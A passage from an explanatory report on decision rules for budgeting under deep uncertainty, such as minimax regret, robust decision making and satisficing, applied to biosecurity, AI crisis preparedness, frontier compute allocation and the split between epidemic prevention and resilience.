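A government also has to explain its choice to people who disagree with it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes a choice that is at least as good under every probability in the set from one that has only the better worst case. Funding the programme has only the better worst case. Citizens who believe the 0.005% estimate would expect $200 million of spending to produce $5 million of benefit, and telling them that other people are more worried may not persuade them.

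Planning for the worst case can also conflict with treating citizens equally. Blanchet and colleagues consider three buildings in an earthquake zone and a government with enough money to protect two. If it fully protects two, exactly one collapses. If it spreads the money evenly, each building has a 1/3 chance of collapse. The expected number of collapses is still one, but nobody knows how the collapses are linked, and in the worst case there is a 1/3 chance that all three buildings collapse together.

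A government that especially dislikes large disasters might measure harm by the square of the number of collapses. The worst-case harm is then 3 for the even split and 1 for the unequal one, so maxmin would leave one building unprotected. The same could happen with vaccines for different regions. The conflict disappears if each collapse counts the same however many there are, as deaths do in the programme example.

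Ambiguity aversion can lead a government to save fewer lives in expectation. Under maxmin, it would pay up to $1 billion a year for the biosecurity programme. At $10 million a life, spending that money on well-understood dangers, such as road accidents, should avert 100 deaths. With equal weights on the three experts, the programme averts an expected 43.5. A government that paid the full $1 billion would therefore give up more than 56 expected lives a year to protect against the possibility that the most worried expert is right. Supporters of maxmin can reply that the 43.5 depends on equal weights, which they never accepted, but the people who would die on the roads have a strong claim to a better justification.

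## Testing budgets against many futures

In robust decision making, an analyst starts with a proposed budget, looks for the circumstances in which it would fail, and only then asks how likely those circumstances are. Linear pooling, geometric pooling and maxmin expected utility all start with the experts' probabilities instead.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed the method at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and described it in 2003 in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They designed it for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. This includes disputes about whether money can reduce AI risk at all, as well as ambiguity about probabilities.

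The idea grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to forecast the war before the ships arrived. Everyone knew roughly which forces would fight, but the modellers declined because they thought their models were useful for insight rather than prediction. Bankes later argued that a model nobody can validate may still be useful if analysts run it under many assumptions and study how the results change. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) still describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

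### The steps on a small scale

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents the method as a cycle that analysts repeat until they have a plan they can defend. Real studies use thousands of cases, but 27 are enough to show how the method works in the programme example.

The analyst first lists the uncertainties, the options, a model that connects them to results, and a measure of success. Here the options are to fund the programme or refuse it. The model is the formula for expected benefit behind the break-even probability, and the measure is the programme's net value after its $200 million cost. Three numbers in the formula are uncertain, and each can take three values:

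| Uncertainty | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.005% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Cost of an epidemic | $0.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |

Combining them in every possible way gives 27 futures. The programme covers its cost in 12 of them and fails in 15.

Next, the analyst looks for a short description of the failures. The programme fails in all nine futures where the probability is 0.005%. It also fails in five of the six remaining futures where it removes only 1% of the risk. The description "the probability is at its lowest or the programme barely works" therefore covers 14 of the 15 failures and wrongly includes only one success. In larger studies, software searches for descriptions like this, balancing accuracy against simplicity. Within these ranges, the cost of an epidemic matters much less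 than its probability and the programme's effectiveness, so the agency should spend its time on those two estimates.

The analyst then revises the plan to address the failures. Suppose the agency moves half of the programme's work to detecting natural outbreaks. This adds $160 million in benefits a year in every future but halves the reduction in engineered risk. The revised programme covers its cost in 15 futures, and its worst annual loss is about $40 million instead of $200 million. But in the most dangerous future it is worth about $5.0 billion a year, compared with $9.8 billion for the original.

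The analyst can repeat the analysis with new plans or new futures. In RAND's 2003 demonstration, on economic growth and the environment, researchers asked a group standing in for the public to imagine surprises that broke with current trends, then tested the leading plan against those too. Practitioners usually leave the final choice to the decision-makers, who can now see what they would give up with each plan.

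### Planning for a drier Colorado River

The Colorado River provides water and power to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010, seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which helps manage the river, began to study whether it could meet their needs until 2060. The bureau asked RAND to try robust decision making, then adopted it for the parts of the study that looked for weaknesses and ways to fix them.

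The analysts took river flows from historical records, evidence of ancient climates and climate models. They combined these flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how managers would operate the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. They then simulated the river system month by month in each one.

One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Current management was likely to miss this goal if the river's long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Similar conditions appear in the historical record, so they were not just a product of the climate models.

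The study then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each package added measures only when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set limits. In futures where water supplies declined, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more emphasis on the environment cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. The states have since gone ahead with the options in these packages that they were least likely to regret.

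In many futures, none of the packages was enough. In follow-up work in 2015, Bloom calculated that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, the region would probably need more radical measures, such as water markets or new technology. The states therefore only had to agree on whether the chance was above or below about 30%. This threshold is much like a break-even probability, except that the analysts found it by testing the plans.

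The bureau already had a detailed simulation of the river. Nobody has anything comparable for AI catastrophe, so an agency would have to vary the model as well as the numbers in it.

It is also too early to say whether robust decision making leads to better results. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) points out that the method is recent, while the policies it informs take decades to play out. Existing evaluations look at how decision-makers use and perceive the method's tools. Any case for the method therefore has to rest mainly on whether its principles make sense.

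### Choosing the smallest possible regret

An agency that wants a recommendation needs a rule for choosing between the plans, such as minimax regret. For each plan and each probability, the analyst calculates the regret, which is how much worse the plan does than the best plan for that probability. The agency then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has argued for using it in public policy, for example when health officials must choose between treatments on incomplete evidence.

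These are the regrets in the programme example, with the original three estimates and a 10% reduction in risk:

| Option | If 0.005% is right | If 0.3% is right | If 1% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | $195 million | $0 | $0 | $195 million |
| Refuse | $0 | $100 million | $800 million | $800 million |

The agency funds the programme, and would do so at any cost up to about $503 million, halfway between the lowest and highest estimates of the benefit. The 0.3% estimate does not affect this limit.

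Manski found that officials who can divide people between two treatments often minimise their largest regret by using both. If an agency could fund any share of the biosecurity programme, the same reasoning would lead it to fund about 80%, and its largest regret would fall to $157 million.

Under maxmin expected utility, counting refusal as zero, which means subtracting its value from every option, can reverse the choice. Regret also avoids this problem because it compares options under one probability at a time, so the subtraction doesn't change the differences between them.

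The table below shows regret in the national example. One unit is roughly the loss from giving up the first 1% of income. As before, the percentages are useful only for comparing rules.

| Rule | Spending, % of GDP a year | Regret if 0.2% is right | Regret if 2% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sceptic | 0 | 0 | 67.4 |
| Geometric pooling | 10.9 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| Minimax regret | 13.7 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
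| Linear pooling | 16.9 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 23.2 | 20.5 | 0 |

Spending more raises the regret if the sceptic is right and lowers it if the worried expert is right. The two regrets are equal at 13.7% of GDP, so any other budget has a larger maximum regret. Linear pooling with equal weights has the lowest average regret, since minimising average regret is the same as maximising expected utility. An agency using linear pooling would choose 13.7% if it gave the worried expert about 34% of the weight.

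Minimax regret is much less sensitive than some other rules to one expert's extreme scepticism. If the sceptic's estimate were zero instead of 0.2%, geometric pooling would recommend no spending, while minimax regret would still recommend 11.6% of GDP. If both experts kept their estimates but the agency thought the spending might be useless, minimax regret would again recommend 11.6%, while maxmin would recommend nothing.

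Like maxmin, however, it takes little account of how many experts hold each estimate. If 99 experts estimate 0.2% and one estimates 10%, it gives a budget of 26.9% of GDP, compared with 2.6% under linear pooling and 39.5% under maxmin. The budget would still be 26.9% if 99 experts estimated 10% and one estimated 0.2%.

### Meeting a set standard

*Satisficing* means choosing a plan that is good enough. The agency sets a standard and looks for a plan that meets it in every future it considers. If none does, the agency can look for the plan that meets the standard in the most futures.

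A plan with low regret can fail such a standard. Suppose the finance ministry says that no biosecurity programme may lose more than $50 million a year, and the agency applies this to the 27 futures:

| Option | Lowest net value | Largest regret | Meets the standard in every future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programme | −$200 million | $200 million | no |
| Revised programme | −$40 million | $4.8 billion | yes |
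| Refuse | $0 | $9.8 billion | yes |

Minimax regret selects the original programme, the only option that fails the standard. The revised programme never loses much, but it misses billions of dollars in benefits if the danger is great and the original programme would have worked well.

The result depends heavily on the standard. A ministry could instead require that the expected annual loss from epidemics, including the cost of any programme, stay below $9.5 billion under each of the three original estimates. Funding the original programme would meet this standard, with a loss of at most $9.2 billion, while refusing to fund it would not, because the loss could reach $10 billion. But if the ministry required benefits to cover costs under every estimate, funding would fail, because the programme would produce only $5 million in benefits if the expert who estimated 0.005% were right.

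In the national example, the government might set a limit on the extinction risk that remains after spending. If the worried expert is right, the risk starts at 2%. Meeting a limit of 1.5% would then take 10% of GDP a year, and meeting a limit of 1.25% would take 20%. Money can remove only half the risk, so no budget can meet a limit below 1%.

### Applications to AI in 2026

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do in any AI crisis. They think ranking dangers by likelihood leaves governments ready for the wrong event. For example, pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

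They looked at four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber crises involving AI. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and collected scenarios to cover the eight combinations. They listed 65 capabilities that a government might need, such as cutting off a deployed model. They then rated 13 of these against the scenarios for effectiveness, side effects and whether anything else could replace them.

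Mengesha and colleagues used five rules to turn the ratings into priorities. One rule, which they call "no-regret", counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects, so it is closer to satisficing than to Savage's regret. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. They suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

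The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five require the same minimum effectiveness rating and so were likely to give similar rankings. The fifth rule counts only capabilities that would decide the outcome. Under that rule, containing deployed models ranks first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualifies in just 4%. The ratings are also preliminary, because members of the research team made them and each capability received at most two.

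One of their findings could matter a lot for budgets if a larger study confirms it. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, while biological scenarios needed few. If one missing capability can make the response fail, funding half of them may buy much less than half the protection. But the method ranks priorities and does not include costs, so an agency could not set a budget from it alone.

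*The case for AI loss of control response planning*, which Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues published at RAND in October 2025, deals with only one of the four kinds of AI crisis.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret directly, but to computing power rather than public money. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. A regulator must fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities without assigning them probabilities. For example, safety research may be only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, it may also speed up capability research, or the danger may continue after AI has overtaken the best human experts.

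For each possibility, Gan calculates how much higher the probability of catastrophe would be under each way of dividing the computing power than under the best division for that possibility. The regulator chooses the division whose largest increase across the possibilities is smallest, subject to a limit on how much service customers lose.

In the main case, the regulator leaves capability research at 50% of computing power and raises safety research from 5% to 14.5%, with the difference coming from customers' share. Under the baseline assumptions, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 58%. The largest regret, 5.9 percentage points, arises when safety research also speeds up capabilities. In the ten possibilities where it does not, regret never exceeds 0.28 points under any of the limits Gan tried.

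This can help a funder decide what to study. In Gan's model, finding out whether safety research speeds up capabilities would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, but finding out whether it is unproductive would not cut the regret, because the regulator would choose much the same division either way.

A budget division can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If the danger continues after AI overtakes human experts, the chosen division can leave a 99.25% chance of catastrophe yet have no regret, because no other division within the limit would do better.

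Regret also depends on the scale used to measure it, and Gan warns that a different scale could change the ranking of the rules. In the paper's figures, better information would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 63.8% to 69.7%, a regret of 5.9 percentage points, when safety research speeds up capabilities and also benefits from growing computing power. When safety research speeds up capabilities but is unproductive and goes out of date, better information would raise the chance only from 1.94% to 2.18%, a regret of 0.24 points. In relative terms, though, the gain is about 9% in the first case and about 12% in the second, so a regulator who cared about proportional improvements would worry more about the second.

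### Probabilities hidden in the choice of futures

An analyst using robust decision making can still settle the argument about probabilities without noticing, by choosing which futures to test. Suppose the analyst tests the original programme at 1,000 annual probabilities between 0.005% and 1%. Two sensible ways of spacing them give different results. If the probabilities are evenly spaced, about 800 are above the break-even probability of 0.2%, and the programme looks robust. If each is larger than the last by the same percentage, only about 300 are above it, and the programme looks like a poor investment.

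In the 2000s, American officials used 15 planning scenarios to list the capabilities the country needed for emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities. They admit that their own method has the same weakness, because it weights every scenario equally, so a type of threat counts for more when more of the chosen scenarios include it. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they chose the most severe, so their selection leans towards the worst cases.

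Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to one of the method's precursors, a rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Starr's rule chooses the option that is best under the largest number of possible sets of probabilities, and it explicitly treats all the sets as equally likely. But as Savage pointed out, anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities can average them into a single figure. That average is 0.50% for the evenly spaced list above and 0.19% for the other. An agency that treated every item on its list as equally likely would therefore be doing linear pooling with weights that nobody had discussed.

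Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, which draws on the view of some philosophers that when evidence is poor, the right opinion is a set of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. In that case, the share of the set that favours a plan is different from the probability that the plan is right. They are not sure that this will persuade people, partly because writers on robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply is weaker still when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

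Minimax regret depends on the highest and lowest estimates, not on the number of futures in which a plan does well. The same is true of a standard that a plan must meet in every future. Someone therefore still has to decide which estimates are plausible enough to include. If the agency dropped the 1% expert from the programme example as an outlier, the largest regret from refusing would fall from $800 million to $100 million. The largest regret from funding would still be $195 million, so the agency would refuse.

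The best defence of robust decision making is that analysts can report the conditions under which a plan fails, not just how many times it fails. If the original programme removes 10% of a $1 trillion risk, it fails when the probability is below 0.2%. This threshold stays the same however many futures the analyst runs and however they are spaced. Decision-makers can then argue openly about whether the real probability is below 0.2%.

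In an early climate policy study described by Mogensen and Thorstad, researchers took this approach to compare carbon taxes alone with a mix of taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 futures. They then showed which probabilities would favour each policy. The mix was better when there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that markets for new technology did not behave as standard economics assumes. RAND's 2003 demonstration similarly ended by describing the bet decision-makers would be making if they ignored the few futures in which their plan failed.

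### Options that nobody would choose

Minimax regret has a further weakness: adding an option that the agency will not choose can change which of the others it prefers. Suppose an official adds a third option to the programme example, which is to relax the existing safety rules for laboratories. This would save $700 million a year but raise the risk of an epidemic by a tenth. The table gives the net value of each option in millions of dollars, compared with refusing the programme and keeping the rules:

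| Option | If 0.005% is right | If 0.3% is right | If 1% is right | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | −195 | 100 | 800 | 195 | 890 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Relax the rules | 695 | 400 | −300 | n/a | 1,100 |

The agency funds the programme when it compares two options, but refuses when relaxing the rules is added as a third, even though that option has the largest regret of all and nothing about the programme has changed. An official who wanted to stop the programme could get this result by adding an option that nobody intended to adopt.

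Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler candidate in an election. If 60% of voters want a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% want only taxes, the mixture wins. If two versions of the mixture are on the ballot, they may split the 60% and let the taxes-only option win. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this as long as what they find acceptable doesn't depend on what else is on the ballot.

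Mogensen and Thorstad prefer satisficing with a fixed standard, such as a minimum income per person, because whether a plan meets it does not depend on the other plans. Much of the work on robust decision making instead defines "good enough" as having low regret, which brings back the spoiler problem because regret is measured against the other plans. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want plans that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding spoilers, because a single policy can always be split into several versions and there is often no natural way to list the options.

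They also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better than regret does. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have stopped it, regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. A government that wants to avoid catastrophe presumably cares about the outcome itself, not only how it compares with what was possible.

This is a good reason to include a fixed standard in a budget appraisal, but the standard alone isn't enough to choose a plan. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating it as a minimum requirement and using other grounds to choose between the plans that pass. That doesn't help when no plan passes. If the government in the national example required an extinction risk below 1%, every budget would fail whenever the worried expert was right. The standard would then give no reason to prefer spending 20% of GDP to spending nothing, even though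 the spending would cut the risk from 2% to 1.25%.

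## Dividing money between prevention and resilience

In the programme example, the agency either funded one programme or refused it. An agency may also have to divide a fixed sum among several programmes, and a dispute about one probability can change the value of some programmes much more than others.

In the allocation example, an agency has $200 million a year and two possible uses for it. A prevention programme would cut by 20% the annual probability, *p*, of an epidemic that someone causes with the help of AI. A resilience programme, such as a reserve of vaccine factories, would cut by 5% the losses from any epidemic, whatever its cause. Each epidemic costs $1 trillion, natural ones have a 1% chance of starting each year, and two equally trusted experts put *p* at 0.1% and 1%. All these numbers are invented. The annual benefits are

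prevention = 20% × *p* × $1 trillion = $200 billion × *p*

resilience = 5% × (1% + *p*) × $1 trillion = $500 million + $50 billion × *p*

| Programme | Benefit if *p* is 0.1% | Benefit if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Resilience | $550 million | $1 billion |

The programmes are worth the same when *p* is 0.33%. That is between the experts' estimates, so the choice depends on the decision rule:

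| Rule | What the agency compares | Prevention | Resilience | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | benefit at *p* = 0.55% | $1,100 million | $775 million | prevention |
| Geometric pooling | benefit at *p* = 0.32% | $634 million | $658 million | resilience |
| Maxmin, on final outcomes | largest expected loss, including the $200 million | $18.2 billion | $19.2 billion | prevention |
| Maxmin, applied by mistake to net benefits | lowest net benefit | $0 | $350 million | resilience |
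| Minimax regret | largest regret | $350 million | $1,000 million | prevention |
| Benefits of at least twice the cost in every case | lowest benefit, which must reach $400 million | $200 million | $550 million | resilience |

Geometric pooling gives a near tie. If the resilience programme removed 4.8% of losses instead of 5%, the agency would choose prevention.

The two maxmin rows differ because, as in the programme example, an analyst who looks only at net benefits ends up planning around the less worried expert's probability estimate.

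The comparison depends as much on the programmes' assumed effects as on *p*. If the prevention programme cut *p* by 10% instead of 20%, the two programmes would be equally good at *p* = 1%, and resilience would be at least as good whichever expert was right.

### Splitting the money

Suppose the agency can divide the $200 million between prevention and resilience, and each programme's effect is proportional to its funding. Under minimax regret, the agency would then put about 74% into prevention, which lowers the largest regret from $350 million to $259 million. If benefits must be at least twice the cost, it can put up to about 43% into prevention. Under either pooling rule, it would still put all the money into one programme, because every dollar does more good in the better one.

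Real programmes usually do the most useful things first. If half the money bought two-thirds of each programme's effect, an even split would be worth about $496 million at *p* = 0.1% and $1,956 million at *p* = 1%. Both figures are within $55 million of the value of giving everything to the better programme. The agency would then lose little by splitting the money without settling the argument about *p*.

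### Why resilience depends less on the disputed probability

Moving from the lowest expert estimate to the highest multiplies the value of prevention by ten but less than doubles the value of resilience, because resilience also works against natural epidemics. If AI-enabled epidemics were impossible, the resilience programme would still be worth $500 million a year, two and a half times its cost.

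The disputed probability matters less for spending that also helps against familiar dangers, and the more common those dangers are, the less it matters. The value of resilience would vary tenfold between the experts' estimates if there were no natural epidemics, just as the value of prevention does, but it would vary by less than a fifth if the annual chance of a natural epidemic were 5%.

A steady value can still be low. If *p* is 1%, an agency that chooses resilience avoids having to settle the dispute but gives up $1 billion a year.

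The agency also needs to know the annual chance of a natural epidemic, *n*. The programmes are worth the same when *p* is a third of *n*. Under both experts' estimates, prevention is therefore at least as good as resilience if *n* is 0.3% or less, and resilience is at least as good as prevention if *n* is 3% or more. The experts' disagreement affects the choice only if *n* is between 0.3% and 3%.

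### How often natural epidemics happen

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year. They modelled how viruses jump from animals to people and then spread through travel. They left out attacks and laboratory accidents, so their results are a good match for the natural epidemics in the example. For influenza and coronaviruses, they found:

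| Deaths worldwide | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 6.3% | 48% |
| 10 million or more | 4.2% | 35% |
| 25 million or more | 2.6% | 23% |
| 100 million or more | 0.6% | 5.8% |

They put the annual chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid-19 at 2–3%. The United States had more than 900,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 28 per 10,000 people. The example's $1 trillion represents an epidemic that kills 100,000 Americans, which should be more common than one that kills 900,000. The assumed 1% therefore looks too low for the United States. The true figure could well be above 3%, in which case the agency would choose resilience whichever expert it believed.

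The loss is also too small for a large pandemic. *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the World Bank volume that contains the simulations, records that global GDP fell by 3.1% in 2020, a loss of roughly $2.7 trillion before counting any deaths. In the simulations, American deaths average 71,000 a year, a loss of $710 billion at $10 million per death, whereas the example's natural epidemics cost an average of $10 billion a year.

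It is hard to believe that $200 million would remove 5% of $710 billion, a return of more than $35 billion a year. Pandemics that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of simulated deaths, and a vaccine reserve built for a much smaller epidemic would barely reduce their toll. An analyst should therefore estimate a resilience programme's effect separately for epidemics of different sizes.

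Experts also disagree about natural pandemics, though these are more familiar than AI-enabled ones. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, reports an estimate drawn from records of nearly 500 epidemics since 1600. The estimated cost of lives lost implies about 400,000 deaths a year worldwide, compared with 2.5 million in the simulations.

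The gap is wider for the worst events. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Bridget Williams describes how participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Most teams started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, but the superforecasters' final median was 3.63% by 2100, or about 0.05% a year. Madhav and colleagues give 0.8% a year for a pandemic of about that size, roughly seventeen times the superforecasters' rate.

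Most forecasters estimated a risk below the historical rate because medicine has improved. One team added that many of the worst epidemics in history struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that few such isolated populations remain. Madhav and colleagues instead expect the risk to rise as people travel more and come into closer contact with wildlife. An agency that moves money to resilience to avoid the argument about AI may therefore still have to decide whether the historical rate overstates or understates the future risk of epidemics.

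### How severity changes the balance

The tournament also asked about engineered pathogens. With the example's effect sizes, prevention is better whenever an engineered epidemic is more than a third as likely as a natural one. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event | Forecasters | Engineered | Natural | Engineered ÷ natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies | superforecasters | 4% | 3.63% | 1.1 |
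| More than 1% of humanity dies | biorisk experts | 10.25% | 8.14% | 1.3 |
| At least 10% of humanity dies | superforecasters | 0.8% | 1% | 0.8 |
| At least 10% of humanity dies | biorisk experts | 3% | 0.85% | 3.5 |
| Extinction | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | biorisk experts | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

Every ratio is above one-third, so prevention is the better choice under both groups' forecasts, even though the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens is 100 times the superforecasters'.

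For smaller epidemics, the comparison favours resilience instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI. In the simulations, a natural epidemic with more than 80,000 deaths has a 6.8% annual chance. The ratio of human-caused to natural risk is therefore between about 0.04 and 0.22.

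An agency therefore has good reason to spend on resilience if it mainly worries about another Covid-19, and on prevention if it mainly worries about the death of a large part of humanity. The table is weak evidence for the second case, since only 14 biorisk experts took part and only seven answered the final survey on the two most severe events. "Engineered" also includes pathogens made without AI.

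The best balance between prevention and resilience may shift over the life of a programme. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the experts' forecasts for a pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity into annual rates. The rate for engineered pandemics nearly doubles, from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, while the rate for natural pandemics rises only from 0.14% to 0.21%. Agencies should use the later rates for a programme that takes several years to build.

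### What prevention money might achieve

The example assumes that $200 million cuts *p* by 20%. The best available evidence on safeguards is a set of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts in its 2025 survey to suppose AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.25%.

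The experts then supposed that governments and companies had adopted two kinds of safeguard. The first kept the weights of the most advanced models private, so that nobody could download and modify them, and protected the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The second legally required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders. With both in place, their median estimate of the risk fell to 0.4%.

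The safeguards therefore remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). If each epidemic cost $1 trillion, the safeguards would be worth $8.5 billion a year. A prevention programme would achieve the example's 20% cut if it raised the chance that both safeguards were in force by about 22 percentage points.

That calculation applies only if AI becomes this helpful to non-experts, and it was still far from that in the mid-2025 laboratory trial. If the agency puts the chance of this happening during the programme at 20%, the expected benefit of full adoption falls from $8.5 billion a year to $1.7 billion. The safeguards may also do some good if AI helps less, but the 0.4% doesn't measure that.

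Forecasters may also be too optimistic about safeguards they have only imagined. One country can require its own companies to keep model weights private, but people can still download models released elsewhere. Most of the cost of these safeguards would fall outside the agency's budget, on DNA suppliers and researchers who use open models, and a proper appraisal has to count it.

### What resilience money might achieve

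Some of the evidence on resilience comes from Covid-19, when the main obstacle to vaccination in most countries was supply. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, fewer than half of the world's people had received one, and only 8% of people in Africa had. Glennerster and colleagues compare the 2022 price of a course of vaccine, less than $60, with its estimated value to society of $6,200. Manufacturers received about a hundredth of the benefit, so they had little reason to build spare factories in advance.

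An agency can use the $6,200 to decide what a reserve is worth. If a pandemic like Covid-19 has a 2.5% chance of starting each year, the capacity to make one extra course in time has an expected value of

2.5% × $6,200 = $155 a year

At the example's 1%, the value is $62 a year. The agency should keep the capacity ready if doing so costs less than that. This value is an upper estimate, because scientists may not find a vaccine that works, and courses that arrive late are worth much less.

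Glennerster and colleagues report that expected losses from all pandemics total $712 billion a year worldwide. Deaths account for 73% of this and lost schooling for 11%, with a life valued at only $1.3 million. On these figures, a $200 million programme would pay for itself if it reduced the loss by about 0.028%.

Much of the benefit would go to other countries, which could wait for someone else to pay. Glennerster and colleagues think this matters less for rich countries than it might seem. They cite work suggesting that the United States alone would gain enough from a universal Covid-19 vaccine to justify large investments in research. An agency can also limit its losses from failed research by offering a prize or a purchase contract that pays companies only if their vaccine works.

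Masks are one of the cheaper measures that have been tested directly. In Bangladesh, researchers found that giving villagers free surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections, confirmed by blood tests, by more than 11%. Using masks does not require knowing which virus is coming, so they would be useful against both natural and engineered respiratory epidemics.

The return on surveillance is harder to establish. The pathogen-detection network in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $12 billion a year. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. If a pandemic that costly has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the network would have to prevent 7.6% of the expected loss to break even, or 3% if the annual chance is 2.5%.

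Whether a warning network can help contain a disease depends on how quickly officials act on its warnings. In the 2003 SARS outbreak, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people, and six of them boarded international flights. Outbreaks began in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within days of the first reported case in Hong Kong. An alarm a week after such a case would have missed the best chance to contain the disease.

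Resilience also needs steady funding. Bertozzi, Fan and colleagues describe a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments fail to turn the lessons of a pandemic into lasting investment. A factory that loses its staff after three quiet years won't cut losses by 5% in the fourth. The agency should therefore compare programmes based on the funding it expects each one to keep.

### Resilience against AI catastrophes

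Vaccines and masks reduce the damage from an epidemic whether or not AI helped to cause it. For other AI disasters, three kinds of spending could count as resilience:

- Cyber defence counts when it limits how far an attack spreads, for example by separating a power station's controls from its office network. Defences that keep attackers out altogether are prevention.
- Incident response includes trained teams, and the legal and technical means to shut down a model that is causing harm.
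- Backup systems include manual controls for the electricity grid and offline copies of hospital records.

Like vaccine factories, these would be useful even without an AI catastrophe, because criminals, storms and faulty software updates also bring down computer systems. If such failures cost a country a hypothetical $50 billion a year, a $200 million programme would pay for itself by cutting that cost by 0.4%, even without counting any protection against AI.

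There is much less evidence on how much this spending would reduce the damage from an AI catastrophe. The safeguards in the 2025 survey make an epidemic less likely, and the experts did not estimate how much a better response would lower the death toll. Mengesha and colleagues' ratings of capabilities for AI crises leave out costs, so they can't be used to estimate the reduction in damage either.

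Resilience also means something different for human extinction, because nobody can reduce the losses by 5% in an event that kills everyone. Food stores or shelters might keep a catastrophe from causing extinction, but an analyst budgeting against extinction would have to count them as prevention.

### Why programmes cannot be judged one at a time

At *p* = 0.55%, both programmes in the allocation example are worth more than three times their cost, but the agency can afford only one.

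Even a government that could borrow the money for both programmes shouldn't simply add their benefits. Prevention leaves fewer epidemics for the resilience programme to soften, so if *p* is 1%, the value of resilience falls from $1 billion to $900 million. The overlap is small because both programmes have modest effects, and would be much larger if each removed half the risk.

For very large projects, there is a further problem, which Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, illustrate with two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a known future date. Each would halve consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and at that date. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so it falls steeply as people become poor:

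| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other. Each project looks worthwhile on its own, because it costs 35% of consumption and society would give up as much as 40% to avert either catastrophe while the other remained. But once society was giving up that much for one, it would give up only 33% of what was left to avert the other, which is less than the 35% cost.

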